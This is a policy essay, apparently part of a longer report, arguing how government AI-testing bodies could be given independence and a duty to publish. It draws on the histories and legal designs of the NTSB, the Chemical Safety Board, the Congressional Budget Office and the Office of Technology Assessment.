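A testing body could not copy these rules exactly, because unemployment figures come out every month, while companies choose when to release new models. A law could instead require a public summary of any government tests within 30 days of a model's release, and a report on wider trends on a fixed date each year. If a summary failed to appear, journalists and legislators would know to ask why, even without knowing what was in it.

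The duty to publish would have to be specific enough for a court to enforce. The House Science Committee's bill allows the US centre's director to publish evaluations but does not require it, so the 2026 halt would still have been legal under it.

Early access to test findings would need different rules from early access to statistics. A minister has little need to see an unemployment figure a day early, but may have to act at once if a model can break into hospital computers. Ministers should receive urgent findings immediately, with no power to edit the report that follows. The developer might get 14 days to correct errors in the draft and point out trade secrets, and longer if it had not yet fixed a dangerous weakness. Meanwhile, the testing body could announce that it was holding something back. It could also publish a list of everyone who saw the draft and what changes they requested,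 which would discourage the softening described above.

A duty to publish could make testing harder. Where access is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad report may refuse to share its next model, and a nervous director at the testing body may avoid tests likely to cause trouble. The law could require the body to publish which models it had asked for, which developers had refused and which dangers it had tested for. That would make refusing more embarrassing, but some companies would still refuse.

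### Reporting to the legislature

In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI because it needed evidence to finish an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. AISI did not confirm the request until September, and then offered a date when MPs would be away for their party conferences. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, Byrne called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He demanded a reply by 15 September and copied in the AI minister.

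Nothing in Byrne's letter suggests that anybody was hiding a finding, but a committee that waits two months for a meeting cannot supervise the testers of a technology that changes this quickly. British civil servants also give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers, so MPs could not count on hearing de Zoete's own opinion. The MPs learned of AISI's November warning from the prime minister.

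A law could require the director to appear before the relevant committee within a few weeks of a request and to send it every finished report. American inspectors general offer a model for urgent cases. An inspector general who finds an especially serious problem reports it to the head of the department, who has seven days to pass the report to Congress and may attach comments. Under the same rule, a minister could dispute a testing body's finding but could not keep it from legislators.

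### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy makes testing safer and more accurate. A report that explains how testers got past a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same. If anyone can download the model, its developer cannot recall the copies already in use. Foreign governments could also learn which attacks the testers can detect. Developers may share more with testers they trust to protect their designs.

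Tests can lose their value once they are public, because developers may train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on a software test that CAISI had created and kept private, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

These are good reasons to withhold attack methods, test questions and unfixed weaknesses, but weaker reasons to hide a test's general result or the fact that it took place. For example, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. They did not publish instructions for the attack.

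When more detail has to stay secret, testers can write a classified report and a public summary. The summary would name the model, the dangers the testers looked for, the overall result and the reason for leaving anything out. Legislators with security clearance would receive the full report so they could check whether the summary was fair. American classification rules already make this easier because they require officials to mark which paragraphs are secret, forbid them to classify information to avoid embarrassment, and let cleared staff challenge classification decisions.

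A public version can still arrive too late. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's spy agencies, replaces secret passages in its reports with asterisks, but the prime minister must clear each report before publication. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. Johnson did not clear it until the day after the December election, and it came out only in July 2020, after Parliament had formed a new committee. A law on AI testing could prevent such a delay by letting the testing body publish its summary after ten days unless the prime minister gave the legislators who had the full report a written objection with reasons.

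## How the National Transportation Safety Board is protected

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and many serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It often blames the government's safety regulators, and nobody else in the executive branch has to approve its reports. The board got its present form after eight years inside a department it had to criticise.

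### Why the board left its department

The first federal air accident investigators worked in the Commerce Department, which now houses the US centre. Congress gave the department this job in 1926, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The department also licensed pilots and ran the navigation aids they relied on. When a crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, the department blamed the airline, but a Senate committee put much of the blame on the department.

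The NTSB took over accident investigation in 1967. Congress wanted it to be independent but placed it inside the new Transportation Department. The department provided the board's personnel and budget services because the board would have fewer than 300 staff. The department also included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control.

The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that separated the two, describes how this arrangement failed. In October 1970 the FAA's two most senior officials asked the board to let their agency rewrite accident reports before publication. They disliked a draft that held the FAA partly responsible for a 1969 collision that killed more than 80 people. The board refused, but its chairman did not tell Congress, and later said he had not thought the request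 was serious.

White House aides also pressed the chairman to get rid of the board's executive director, a civil servant and a Democrat. A former aide to a Republican senator took over the work and tried to change the board's definition of "probable cause", although he had no background in aviation safety. In early 1973 a department official warned that Republican members might be "disciplined" if the board's annual report again raised doubts about its place in the department.

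The committee had a Democratic majority and was writing weeks after President Nixon resigned, so it had some reason to make these events look as bad as possible. The letters it printed give a more mixed account than its conclusions do. The chairman wrote that the official had soon told him to ignore the threat, and several members knew of no attempt by the department to change an accident report. But the committee argued that the board also had to look independent, because the public would not trust investigators who seemed to work for the agency under investigation. Congress agreed, and the board became a separate agency in April 1975.

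### The design

The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. Under the U.S. Code's *General organization* section on the board, no more than three may come from one party, and at least three must have technical or professional expertise. Members serve five-year terms that end in different years, and they may stay on until they are replaced. By law, the president can remove them only for cause. The Senate must confirm the chair in a separate vote.

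The law also makes the board's decisions hard to hide. A majority of members may discuss business in private, but only with the board's general counsel present and, where possible, a member from each party. They may not vote at such a meeting, and they must later publish a summary of it.

The U.S. Code's *National Transportation Safety Board* chapter requires the board to send Congress a copy of its budget request at the same time as it sends the request to the White House. No other agency may insist on reviewing the request first. If the president proposes a smaller amount, legislators can see what the board thought it needed. AISI and the US centre have no comparable right.

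This rule makes a cut visible but does not prevent one, and the board still depends on annual appropriations. During the 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19, it had to send home more than 90% of its staff, and its investigators did not travel to about 20 accidents they would normally have examined.

The board has no power to write safety rules, fine companies or ground aircraft. This limits its influence, but it also means the board never has to investigate the failure of its own rules. An agency that had approved an aircraft's design would be tempted to blame the pilot if it crashed.

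### From an accident to a recommendation

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The board sent investigators and invited Boeing, the airline, a Boeing supplier and several unions to take part. The FAA takes part in all of the board's aviation investigations.

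The board calls these participants parties. They send technical staff, who join groups that examine particular subjects, such as the aircraft's structure or its maintenance records. They cannot send lawyers or insurers. Each group writes up the facts, and the parties can correct errors. The board's staff then analyse the evidence and draft the report without the parties. A party may submit its own view of the cause, which the board publishes with the other evidence.

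In February the board published a preliminary report. Four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing when the plane left Boeing's factory. Workers had opened the panel so that others could repair damaged rivets, but Boeing had no record of who they were. In March the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to a Senate committee that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the team that worked on the doors, and Boeing supplied them that day.

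Boeing broke the rules for parties to the investigation in June by giving reporters unpublished details. The board stopped sharing its evidence with the company and barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing that August. The board could penalize Boeing and still get information because it can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence or testify, and ask a federal court to enforce them.

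The board voted on the cause at a public meeting in June 2025. It found that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that ineffective supervision by the FAA had contributed. It then sent recommendations to both.

The transportation secretary has 90 days to answer any recommendation the board makes to the department. The secretary must accept it with a timetable, accept part of it, or refuse it and give reasons, and the public can read the reply. Boeing had no similar duty to answer the board's recommendations.

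People who sue for damages over an accident may not use any part of the board's report as evidence. The 1974 committee wanted to keep the board out of such disputes. If a finding of probable cause could decide a billion-dollar case, the parties would have much more reason to fight over the report's wording. Lawyers can still use the factual records that investigators collect, so the rule does not deprive victims of the evidence.

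Letting companies help with fact-finding risks biasing the investigation. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone, but some of the facts they provide could cost their employer money. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* reports that some experts wanted the board to rely more on government laboratories and universities instead. That might reduce bias, but few outsiders could explain how a particular factory keeps its records.

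### The board's record

The board has roughly 400 staff. OpenTheBooks, a group that tracks public spending, puts the board's spending at $127 million in 2023, about $131 million in 2024 and about $148 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is almost twice AISI's £60 million and nearly fifteen times the US centre's $10 million a year.

Since 1967 the board has made more than 15,000 recommendations, and by its own count recipients have adopted about four in five. This is a good record for a body that cannot compel anyone, but a change to a manual counts the same as an expensive new safety system. The figure also leaves out how long adoption took. After a crash in 1969, the board began asking for automatic systems to prevent train collisions. Congress did not require them until 2008, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

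The delay was shorter in the Alaska Airlines case. The plane's cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound, so the recording of the accident was lost. In 2018 the board had asked the FAA to require recorders that kept 25 hours, but the FAA had only proposed this for new aircraft. Congress extended the requirement to existing airliners four months after the accident. In cases like these, the board had already published a solution that legislators could use when an accident made them want to act.

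### Two dismissals

On 5 May 2025, a White House official emailed Alvin Brown, the board's Democratic vice chair, ending his appointment immediately and giving no reason. Brown, whose term ran until the end of 2026, sued in June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. In Democracy Forward's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), his lawyers argued that Congress may protect members of expert boards from dismissal if the boards lack substantial executive power. He later added a claim of discrimination. Fortune (2026) reports that Brown and a member of the rail regulator, whom Trump also dismissed, were the only Black members of their boards.

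In February 2026, before the court had ruled, the Senate voted 50 to 45 to give Brown's seat to John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines pilot and executive, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026) reports. Brown filed a second suit asking the court to remove DeLeeuw and return the seat, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*.

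On 31 October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed both cases. The Supreme Court's June ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* had left open whether Congress could protect members of a body that only investigates and reports. Friedrich held that the board's members use executive power, so the president may remove them at will. This is one trial judge's decision, and Brown has until the end of December to appeal. The board also has powers that a testing body might lack, such as issuing subpoenas and hearing appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended. A testing body without them could argue that the ruling does not apply to it, but it would be unwise to depend on winning.

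In March 2026 Trump also dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican member. Inman said nobody had given him a reason, according to AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet. The limit of three members per party did not protect either man, because it applies only to appointments.

The dismissals have not visibly softened the board's findings. It criticised the FAA over the Alaska Airlines accident seven weeks after Brown left. In January 2026 it reported on the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter that had killed 67 people near Washington a year earlier. It found the FAA had put a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and had failed to act on warnings. Homendy, a Democrat, remained chair. The rule on dismissal failed the first time a president ignored it, and career investigators, fixed procedures and public meetings probably did more to preserve the board's candour.

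The board's capacity is less secure because it needs three members to use its powers. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, reported that Michael Graham's departure would leave exactly three unless another member took office before 2 October. If the board had only three members, a president could stop it from adopting any report by dismissing one. A founding law could guard against this by letting career staff publish finished reports when the board lacks a quorum.

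### The Chemical Safety Board

In 1990 Congress used the NTSB as the model for the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates explosions and leaks at refineries and chemical plants. The two boards have very similar legal protection but different histories.

| | NTSB | Chemical Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five, with five-year terms | Five, with five-year terms |
| Party limit | No more than three from one party | None |
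| Legal grounds for dismissal | Inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance | Inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance |
| Budget requests | Congress gets them at the same time | Congress gets them at the same time |
| Regulators' deadline to reply | 90 days | 180 days |
| Spending in 2025 | About $148 million | About $14 million |

The Chemical Safety Board did not open until 1998 because it had no money. Trump proposed closing it in every budget of his first term, but Congress kept funding it. In 2025 he again proposed closing it, by the end of September 2026. The administration argued that the board duplicated work that the environmental and workplace safety regulators could do. One could similarly argue that the NTSB duplicates work the FAA could do, but no recent president has tried to abolish the NTSB.

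The legal differences are too small to explain this. Almost everyone travels, including members of Congress, who fly home most weeks. An air crash is national news, and bereaved families have become effective lobbyists for the NTSB. Chemical accidents mostly harm workers and people who live near the plants, few of whom have much political influence.

The NTSB is also harder to replace. It leads every civil aviation investigation, and an international treaty obliges the United States to investigate crashes on its territory. Airlines and manufacturers want passengers to believe that somebody impartial has found the cause. Regulators can investigate the same accidents as the Chemical Safety Board, so a president can more easily present that board as unnecessary.

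Its small size has made matters worse, because a body with a few dozen staff has little room for mistakes. In 2015 its chair resigned under pressure from Congress after quarrelling publicly with other members. From May 2020 it had only one member for more than a year and a half, and it built up a backlog of about 20 investigations. Each problem like these gives its opponents another argument for closing it.

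The US centre looks more like the Chemical Safety Board in this respect. It is small, other agencies could claim to do its work, and few voters would notice if it were gone.

### What carries over to AI testing

Several parts of the NTSB's design would suit AI testers with little change. Testers should not work for officials who promote or regulate the industry, because some of their findings will concern those officials' mistakes. A testing body could send its budget request to the legislature and the government at the same time. A minister or regulator could be required to answer its recommendations in writing, although the NTSB's 90-day deadline is too long when a company may release a new model within weeks.

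The NTSB's rule for companies is also useful for AI testing. A developer could explain how its model works, help set up the tests and correct factual errors, but it would take no part in deciding what the results meant. AISI and the US centre could adopt this rule in their agreements with developers without waiting for a law.

The ban on using reports in damages suits is harder to copy. A similar ban for testing bodies might make developers more willing to share their models. But the NTSB reports on an accident that has already happened, while a testing body may warn a developer months before anyone is hurt. If the developer ignores the warning, the victims should probably be able to tell a court about it. A law could let victims use the test results and the date the developer received them, but exclude the testers' opinions on who was to blame.

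The NTSB's work also begins with an event that nobody can hide. When an airliner crashes, the public expects a report and will ask where it is. An AI testing body works before any accident, so no event prompts the public to ask about a test that never took place. If the body prevents a disaster, it cannot easily prove that the disaster would have happened. It therefore has less chance to build the kind of reputation that has protected the NTSB from closure. A body that investigated AI accidents would fit the NTSB's model much better, but it could not replace testing before release, since some accidents might be catastrophic.

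The NTSB differs from AISI most in its access to evidence. It can take charge of wreckage and demand records, so it lost little when it stopped Boeing from seeing the evidence it had gathered. If a developer leaked AISI's draft findings, AISI could also shut the developer out, but the developer could respond by withholding its next model.

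## How the Congressional Budget Office earned its credibility

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is part of Congress, so no president can dismiss its director. President Trump could dismiss two members of the National Transportation Safety Board because that board is part of the executive branch. The CBO has told presidents of both parties that their plans would cost more, or achieve less, than they claimed. Congress could remove the director or close the office fairly easily, but it has done neither in more than fifty years.

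### What the office does

CBO had 274 staff in March 2026, according to its director, Phillip Swagel, in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations*. Each winter they forecast the economy and project federal spending, revenue and deficits for the next ten years, assuming that most current laws stay the same. This projection is called the baseline. When a committee approves a bill, CBO publishes a cost estimate showing how much the bill would change spending and revenue relative to the baseline.

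Suppose a bill would let five million more people join a health programme that spends $6,000 a year on each member. If they all joined, the bill would cost $30 billion a year. CBO's analysts might expect only three million to join, which lowers the cost to $18 billion. Some of the three million would give up insurance from their employers, who might then pay them higher taxable wages. If that brought in $1 billion of tax, the estimate would be $17 billion. Every step involves judgement, so a bill's sponsors can nearly always find something to dispute.

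Before 1974 Congress relied mostly on the president's budget office for its figures, which put it at a disadvantage in any argument with the president about money. Those arguments became bitter under President Nixon. In 1972 Congress passed a water pollution law over Nixon's veto, and Nixon then released less than half of the money it provided for the first two years. Nixon also accused Congress of being unable to control its own spending, and many members thought he was partly right. In response, Congress passed the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which limited the president's power to withhold money, gave each chamber a budget committee, and created CBO to supply the committees with figures of their own.

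### A thin legal design

The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate (by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator) appoint the director after hearing from the two budget committees. The U.S. Code's *§ 601. Establishment* requires them to choose "without regard to political affiliation". The director's four-year term ends on 3 January of the year before each presidential election. Budget Counsel's *CBA, as Enacted* shows that an earlier version of the 1974 bill would have set a six-year term and required both chambers to approve the appointment, but the final Act included neither safeguard.

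A majority of either chamber of Congress can remove the CBO director by resolution, without giving a reason or consulting the other chamber. On paper, the director therefore has less job security than members of the National Transportation Safety Board.

Congress funds CBO through the yearly spending bill for Congress itself. The president must include Congress's requests in the national budget without changing them, and the White House budget office has no control over when CBO spends its money. But the law guarantees no minimum. It authorizes "such sums as may be necessary", so a hostile majority could give CBO very little.

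CBO's design does protect it from presidents. Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics within hours of a bad jobs report, but could only complain about CBO's director, Swagel. Even the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, is more exposed to presidents than CBO is. In November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to lead GAO for 15 years (Rosenberg, 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). If confirmed, Ueland would decide whether to sue his former colleagues for withholding money. The nomination faced obstacles in the Senate (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*).

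Custom fills some of the gaps in CBO's founding law. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* (2019) cites press reports that the House and Senate budget committees take turns recommending a director, and that congressional leaders have always accepted their choice. Nothing obliges them to continue. The same report shows that Congress can be slow to fill the post, leaving CBO under two successive acting directors between April 1987 and March 1989. The staff kept producing estimates, which suggests that the office did not depend too heavily on one person.

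When different parties control the two chambers, they have to agree on a director. In 2023 a Democratic president pro tempore, Patty Murray, and a Republican Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, reappointed Swagel, according to ExecutiveGov's *Congress Extends Phillip Swagel’s Term as Budget Office Director*. His term ends on 3 January 2027, just as Democrats take control of both chambers, so they could replace him without Republican votes. He may stay until they appoint a successor.

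### What Alice Rivlin added

The first director, Alice Rivlin, took office in February 1975, seven months after the Act passed. The Senate's budget committee wanted her, but the House committee preferred another candidate. Rivlin later said that the House committee's chairman, Al Ullman, did not want a woman in the job. She got the job after Ullman moved to a different committee.

Rivlin decided that CBO would not recommend policies, although the Act did not require this. The Act calls for a yearly discussion of "national budget priorities", including alternative ways to divide the money, which another director might have used to promote favourite programmes. Rivlin's staff set out the options, with their costs and the arguments for and against them, and left the choice to Congress. A Republican could therefore use CBO's figures without endorsing the views of Rivlin, a Democrat.

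The Act requires CBO to hire staff on merit, without regard to party. Rivlin followed this rule by recruiting economists and budget specialists rather than giving jobs to members' allies. She also published CBO's work and talked to reporters. Some members had expected CBO to work quietly in the background, and House appropriators funded fewer staff than she wanted.

CBO faced an early test in 1977, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. It found that President Carter's energy plan would save less oil than the administration claimed. Four years later, President Reagan's officials forecast that the budget would balance by 1984, while CBO projected a deficit. The 1984 deficit was $185 billion, far more than even CBO had expected. By then, each party had seen CBO contradict the other's president.

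Later directors made CBO's methods easier to check. *Transparency at CBO* (CBO, 2026) reports that in 2025 the agency published 51 data files, released computer code from its models and answered 37 written questions from members of Congress after hearings. It also had outsiders review its work and compared its old forecasts with what happened. When CBO finishes a cost estimate, it sends copies to the bill's sponsor and to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees. It posts the estimate online at about the same time, so the majority has little time to prepare a response or ask for changes before the estimate is public.

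CBO keeps its answer confidential when a member asks about a proposal that is not yet public, so members can drop a bad idea without embarrassment. Developers who show AISI an unreleased model get a similar benefit. But once a bill is public and moving through Congress, CBO's estimate becomes public too, whereas a model can go on sale without its test results being published.

A future director could abandon many of these habits without breaking the law. They have lasted partly because members of both parties expect them and would notice if an estimate went to one side first.

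### The Clinton health plan

In 1993 President Clinton proposed health insurance for every American. His administration said the plan would reduce federal deficits by almost $60 billion by 2000. In February 1994 CBO estimated that the plan would instead increase deficits by $74 billion, but would produce savings in the longer run. CBO also concluded that the compulsory premiums from employers and individuals belonged in the federal budget. That conclusion helped opponents portray the plan as a huge expansion of government.

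CBO's director, Robert Reischauer, had little reason to expect either party to reward his candour. He owed his job to Democratic leaders, and Democrats still controlled both chambers. They were angry about the estimate but did not remove him. The plan failed that autumn without a vote in either chamber, for many reasons besides the estimate. Republicans then won control of Congress and replaced him early in 1995, when his term was over.

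### The 2017 health bills

In March 2017 CBO estimated that a Republican bill to replace much of President Obama's health law would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. The White House attacked the office, and its budget director, Mick Mulvaney, suggested that CBO might no longer be needed. In May the House passed a revised version without waiting for a new estimate. CBO's new estimate, published three weeks later, was 23 million.

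That July some House Republicans tried to punish CBO through its budget. One amendment would have abolished its 89-person Budget Analysis Division, saving $15 million. The amendment's supporters wanted the rest of the office to combine estimates from think tanks. All eight former directors, appointed under both parties, signed a letter defending CBO. The Republican-controlled House rejected the amendment by 309 votes to 116, and a similar one by 314 to 107. More than 100 Republicans voted against each.

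The critics had a reasonable complaint, because the office that members voted to keep did not always produce accurate estimates. CBO had assumed that many people bought insurance only because the law fined them if they didn't. Congress removed the fine from 2019, and CBO expected 4 million more uninsured people that year. The Census Bureau found an increase of about 1 million. CBO had already lowered its estimate of the fine's effect by then.

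### The 2025 tax law

CBO estimated that the tax and spending law of July 2025 would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, excluding interest, according to the American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO's Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. While Congress was debating the bill, Trump claimed that Democrats controlled CBO. But CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, had worked in President George W. Bush's Treasury, and a Republican senator had led the search that chose him, as Roll Call's *Sources* (2019) reported. The attacks were also partly misdirected, because the Joint Committee on Taxation, another congressional staff, had estimated the tax provisions, and CBO must use that committee's figures for tax bills.

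Senate Republicans bypassed the estimate. The law lets the budget committees decide which estimates count when the Senate enforces its budget rules. The Senate committee's chairman chose a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. The Senate's bill reduced deficits by about $500 billion against that baseline but increased them by $3.3 trillion against the usual one. CBO published both figures, so the public could still see the normal figure that the majority had set aside for the vote.

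The pressure continued after the law passed. That September, a White House spokesman dismissed CBO's economic forecast, according to *CBO slashes economic growth forecast for 2025 as Trump tariffs heat up* (Hussein, 2025). At a November hearing, members of the House Budget Committee pressed Swagel to accept an independent audit. Yet in *Top Moments* (House Budget Committee, 2025), its account of the hearing, the committee's majority promoted Swagel's statement that the new law would lower health insurance premiums. At the same hearing, the committee's senior Democrat quoted CBO's work on rising costs for families. Both parties evidently still thought CBO figures would persuade people.

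Congress did not cut CBO's budget in response. Figures in Swagel's last two budget requests imply that it rose from $70 million in fiscal 2025 to about $74.8 million in 2026, $1 million less than he had asked for. The office still expected to shrink to about 268 staff in 2026, because of higher pay and security costs rather than retaliation. Its director has not become noticeably more cautious either. In October 2026 Swagel said that the economy would have to grow by 5% or 6% a year to steady the national debt without other changes, while the Treasury secretary had suggested 3% (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*).

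Early results favour CBO over the White House. The CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* (2026), from a group that campaigns for lower deficits, compares the forecasts that Trump's economic advisers made with later figures. The advisers expected growth of about 4% a year, but the economy grew by about 2.5% in fiscal 2025 and 2.2% in 2026. They forecast a 2026 deficit of $1.7 trillion, but it was nearly $2 trillion. In February 2026 CBO raised its estimate of the law's cost to $4.2 trillion through 2034, including interest and effects on the economy, while the advisers had predicted $1.8 trillion. As CRFB points out, tariffs and other events also affected these outcomes, so the results do not prove that either side judged the law itself correctly.

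### How accurate the forecasts are

CBO has tracked the accuracy of its forecasts since 1976, which is stronger evidence than two good years. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (CBO, 2023) compares the agency's forecasts with the White House's and with an average of about 50 private ones. The table below gives the root mean square error. To calculate it, CBO squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count for more. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within this distance of the forecast.

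| Forecast | CBO | White House | Private average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, two years | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Economic growth, five years | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate, two years | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate, five years | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Inflation, two years | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Inflation, five years | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Ten-year interest rate, two years | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
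| Ten-year interest rate, five years | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

All figures are percentage points, and most of the differences are small. CBO's forecasts are slightly more accurate than the White House's and about as accurate as those of private forecasters, who missed the same recessions.

The White House's forecasts are more optimistic than CBO's. Its five-year growth forecasts were too high by an average of 0.5 points a year, compared with 0.2 for CBO. In a $30 trillion economy, an error of 0.5 points a year makes the economy look about $750 billion too large by the fifth year. If the government collects 17% of that in tax, it would overestimate that year's revenue by nearly $130 billion. CBO's average error would lead to an overestimate of about $50 billion. Part of the difference may be legitimate, because the White House assumes that Congress will adopt the president's policies. The White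 House was less biased on interest rates, which it overestimated by an average of 0.5 points over five years, compared with 0.9 for CBO.

CBO also makes errors in the same direction for years. In *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections*, former Treasury official Bruce Thompson (2026) writes that CBO underestimated corporate tax receipts in five of the last six years. He blames CBO for ignoring how lower tax rates encourage investment. That explanation is debatable, but because CBO publishes its record, he can at least make the argument with CBO's own numbers.

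CBO earned its reputation by being about as accurate as the best available forecasters, not tilting its figures towards the president, and letting people see when it was wrong. An AI testing body could keep a similar record. For example, it might predict how soon freely downloadable models would match the hacking ability of a model it had just tested, then check the prediction a year later. It would have fewer outcomes to check than an economist, because nobody can observe an attack that a warning prevented.

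### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lost its funding in 1995, even though, like CBO, it worked for Congress, employed experts and avoided telling members how to vote. In some ways it had better legal protection than CBO.

| | CBO | OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the head | Leaders of the two chambers | A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties |
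| Head's term | Four years | Six years |
| Who could remove the head | Either chamber | The board |
| Source of money | Congress's yearly spending bill | Congress's yearly spending bill |
| Budget in 1995 | About $23 million | About $22 million |
| Typical work | Cost estimates, often within days or weeks | Studies that often took more than a year |
| When Congress needed it | Before most votes on bills | When a committee wanted a study |

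The board gave both parties an equal say over OTA's director and studies, but it could not fund the office. The new Republican majority had promised to shrink government and wanted to start with Congress. The House voted to keep a smaller OTA, but the final spending bill provided only enough money to close it. Two years later, Congress removed OTA from the list of offices that CBO could ask for help.

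CBO was much harder to do without than OTA, which Congress could close without delaying any votes. The 1974 Act requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, apart from spending bills. If a bill breaks certain budget limits, a single senator can object, and its supporters then usually need 60 votes to continue. Applying these rules requires a cost estimate, so if Congress had closed CBO in 1995, it would have had to find another scorekeeper within weeks.

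The same Republican majority relied on CBO that autumn. During a government shutdown in November 1995, Republicans made President Clinton agree to aim for a balanced budget within seven years, as measured by CBO's estimates instead of the more optimistic White House figures he had preferred. They could insist on CBO's estimates partly because the office had embarrassed Clinton over the health plan, so nobody could easily call it a Republican tool.

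CBO's role in daily procedure probably made a large difference, but a single comparison with OTA cannot prove it, because the two offices also differed in other ways. Some Republicans had resented OTA since it criticised President Reagan's missile defence plans in the 1980s, and others found its studies too slow. CBO's estimates also happened to suit a party that wanted to cut spending. The 2017 amendments are further evidence that procedure mattered, because even CBO's opponents proposed a substitute for its estimates rather than having the House work without any.

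Because CBO's estimates matter in congressional procedure, they also attract pressure, including attempts to avoid an estimate by rewriting the baseline. The House's vote in May 2017 shows that members in a hurry will skip an estimate when the rules let them. Swagel says that CBO finishes a cost estimate before a floor vote "in almost all cases", which it can do only by working to Congress's timetable.

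No comparable procedure depends on the US centre or AISI. A government could create one by requiring a recent test summary before any department buys an advanced AI model. Departments buy AI often, so they would quickly notice if the testers lost staff. They would also press for fast and favourable results, and testers might spend too much time on routine purchases and too little on the most dangerous models. Accepting any honest summary, even an unfavourable one, would reduce the pressure on testers to pass models.

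### What a tester for Congress could do

Congress could create its own AI testing office modeled on CBO, with a director the president could not dismiss. The main legal limit comes from *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which concerned an attempt to make budget estimates automatically binding.

A 1985 law set a maximum deficit for each year. If CBO and the White House budget office predicted a larger deficit, they had to calculate the spending cuts needed to remove the excess. They sent their figures to the comptroller general, the head of GAO, who reviewed them and reported the final cuts. The president then had to order exactly those cuts.

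The Supreme Court struck down this procedure by seven votes to two. Congress could remove the comptroller general, so the majority treated the post as part of the legislature. The comptroller general was carrying out the law by deciding which cuts it required, and carrying out the law is the executive's job. Although Congress had never removed a comptroller general, the majority thought an official whom Congress could remove would be likely to do what Congress wanted.

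The ruling still shapes CBO's role. Under a 2010 budget law, certain automatic cuts depend on a running total of what new laws cost. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) explains that CBO supplies information, but the White House budget office keeps the total and orders any cuts, generally using its own estimates. Congress can require the office to use CBO's figures for a particular bill, but has rarely done so.

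A congressional AI testing office could therefore test models, publish the results, brief members and testify. The Supreme Court accepted in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that congressional appointees may do the same kind of investigative and informative work as congressional committees. But the office could not license developers, fine them or block a release. Congress also could not make the president ban any model that the office rated as dangerous, because the office would then be deciding how the law applied, as the comptroller general had. Congress could require the commerce secretary to respond publicly to the rating, as the transportation secretary must respond to the National Transportation Safety Board, but the commerce secretary would still make the decision.

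Getting access to unreleased models would be difficult. The office could sign voluntary agreements with developers, as the US centre does. If a developer refused, a congressional committee could issue a subpoena, because Congress may demand evidence it needs for writing laws. Committees normally use subpoenas to get documents and testimony, and no court has decided whether a subpoena could force a company to let engineers attack an unreleased model for several weeks. A lawsuit over that could easily continue past the model's launch.

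A congressional AI tester could more easily get the government's own test results if it had the same right to information as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). By law, federal agencies must give CBO any available material its director considers necessary, and CBO must keep it as confidential as the agency would. In 2024 Congress strengthened this right, so that a later law can limit it only by saying so explicitly. A congressional tester with this right could have asked for the results that the US centre stopped publishing in June 2026. Legislators could then have judged whether security justified the halt, even if the details stayed secret.

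A legal right to agency data can have gaps, as CBO found. For years the Education Department gave it data on the incomes of students with federal grants and loans. In 2024 the department began to get some of this information directly from the tax authority. That made it protected tax data, which CBO had no legal right to see for this purpose. In 2026 Swagel was still asking Congress to change the tax law. An administration that wanted to keep AI test results from Congress might similarly move the testing to an intelligence agency with stricter disclosure rules. To prevent this, the law creating the office would have to explicitly cover classified tests.

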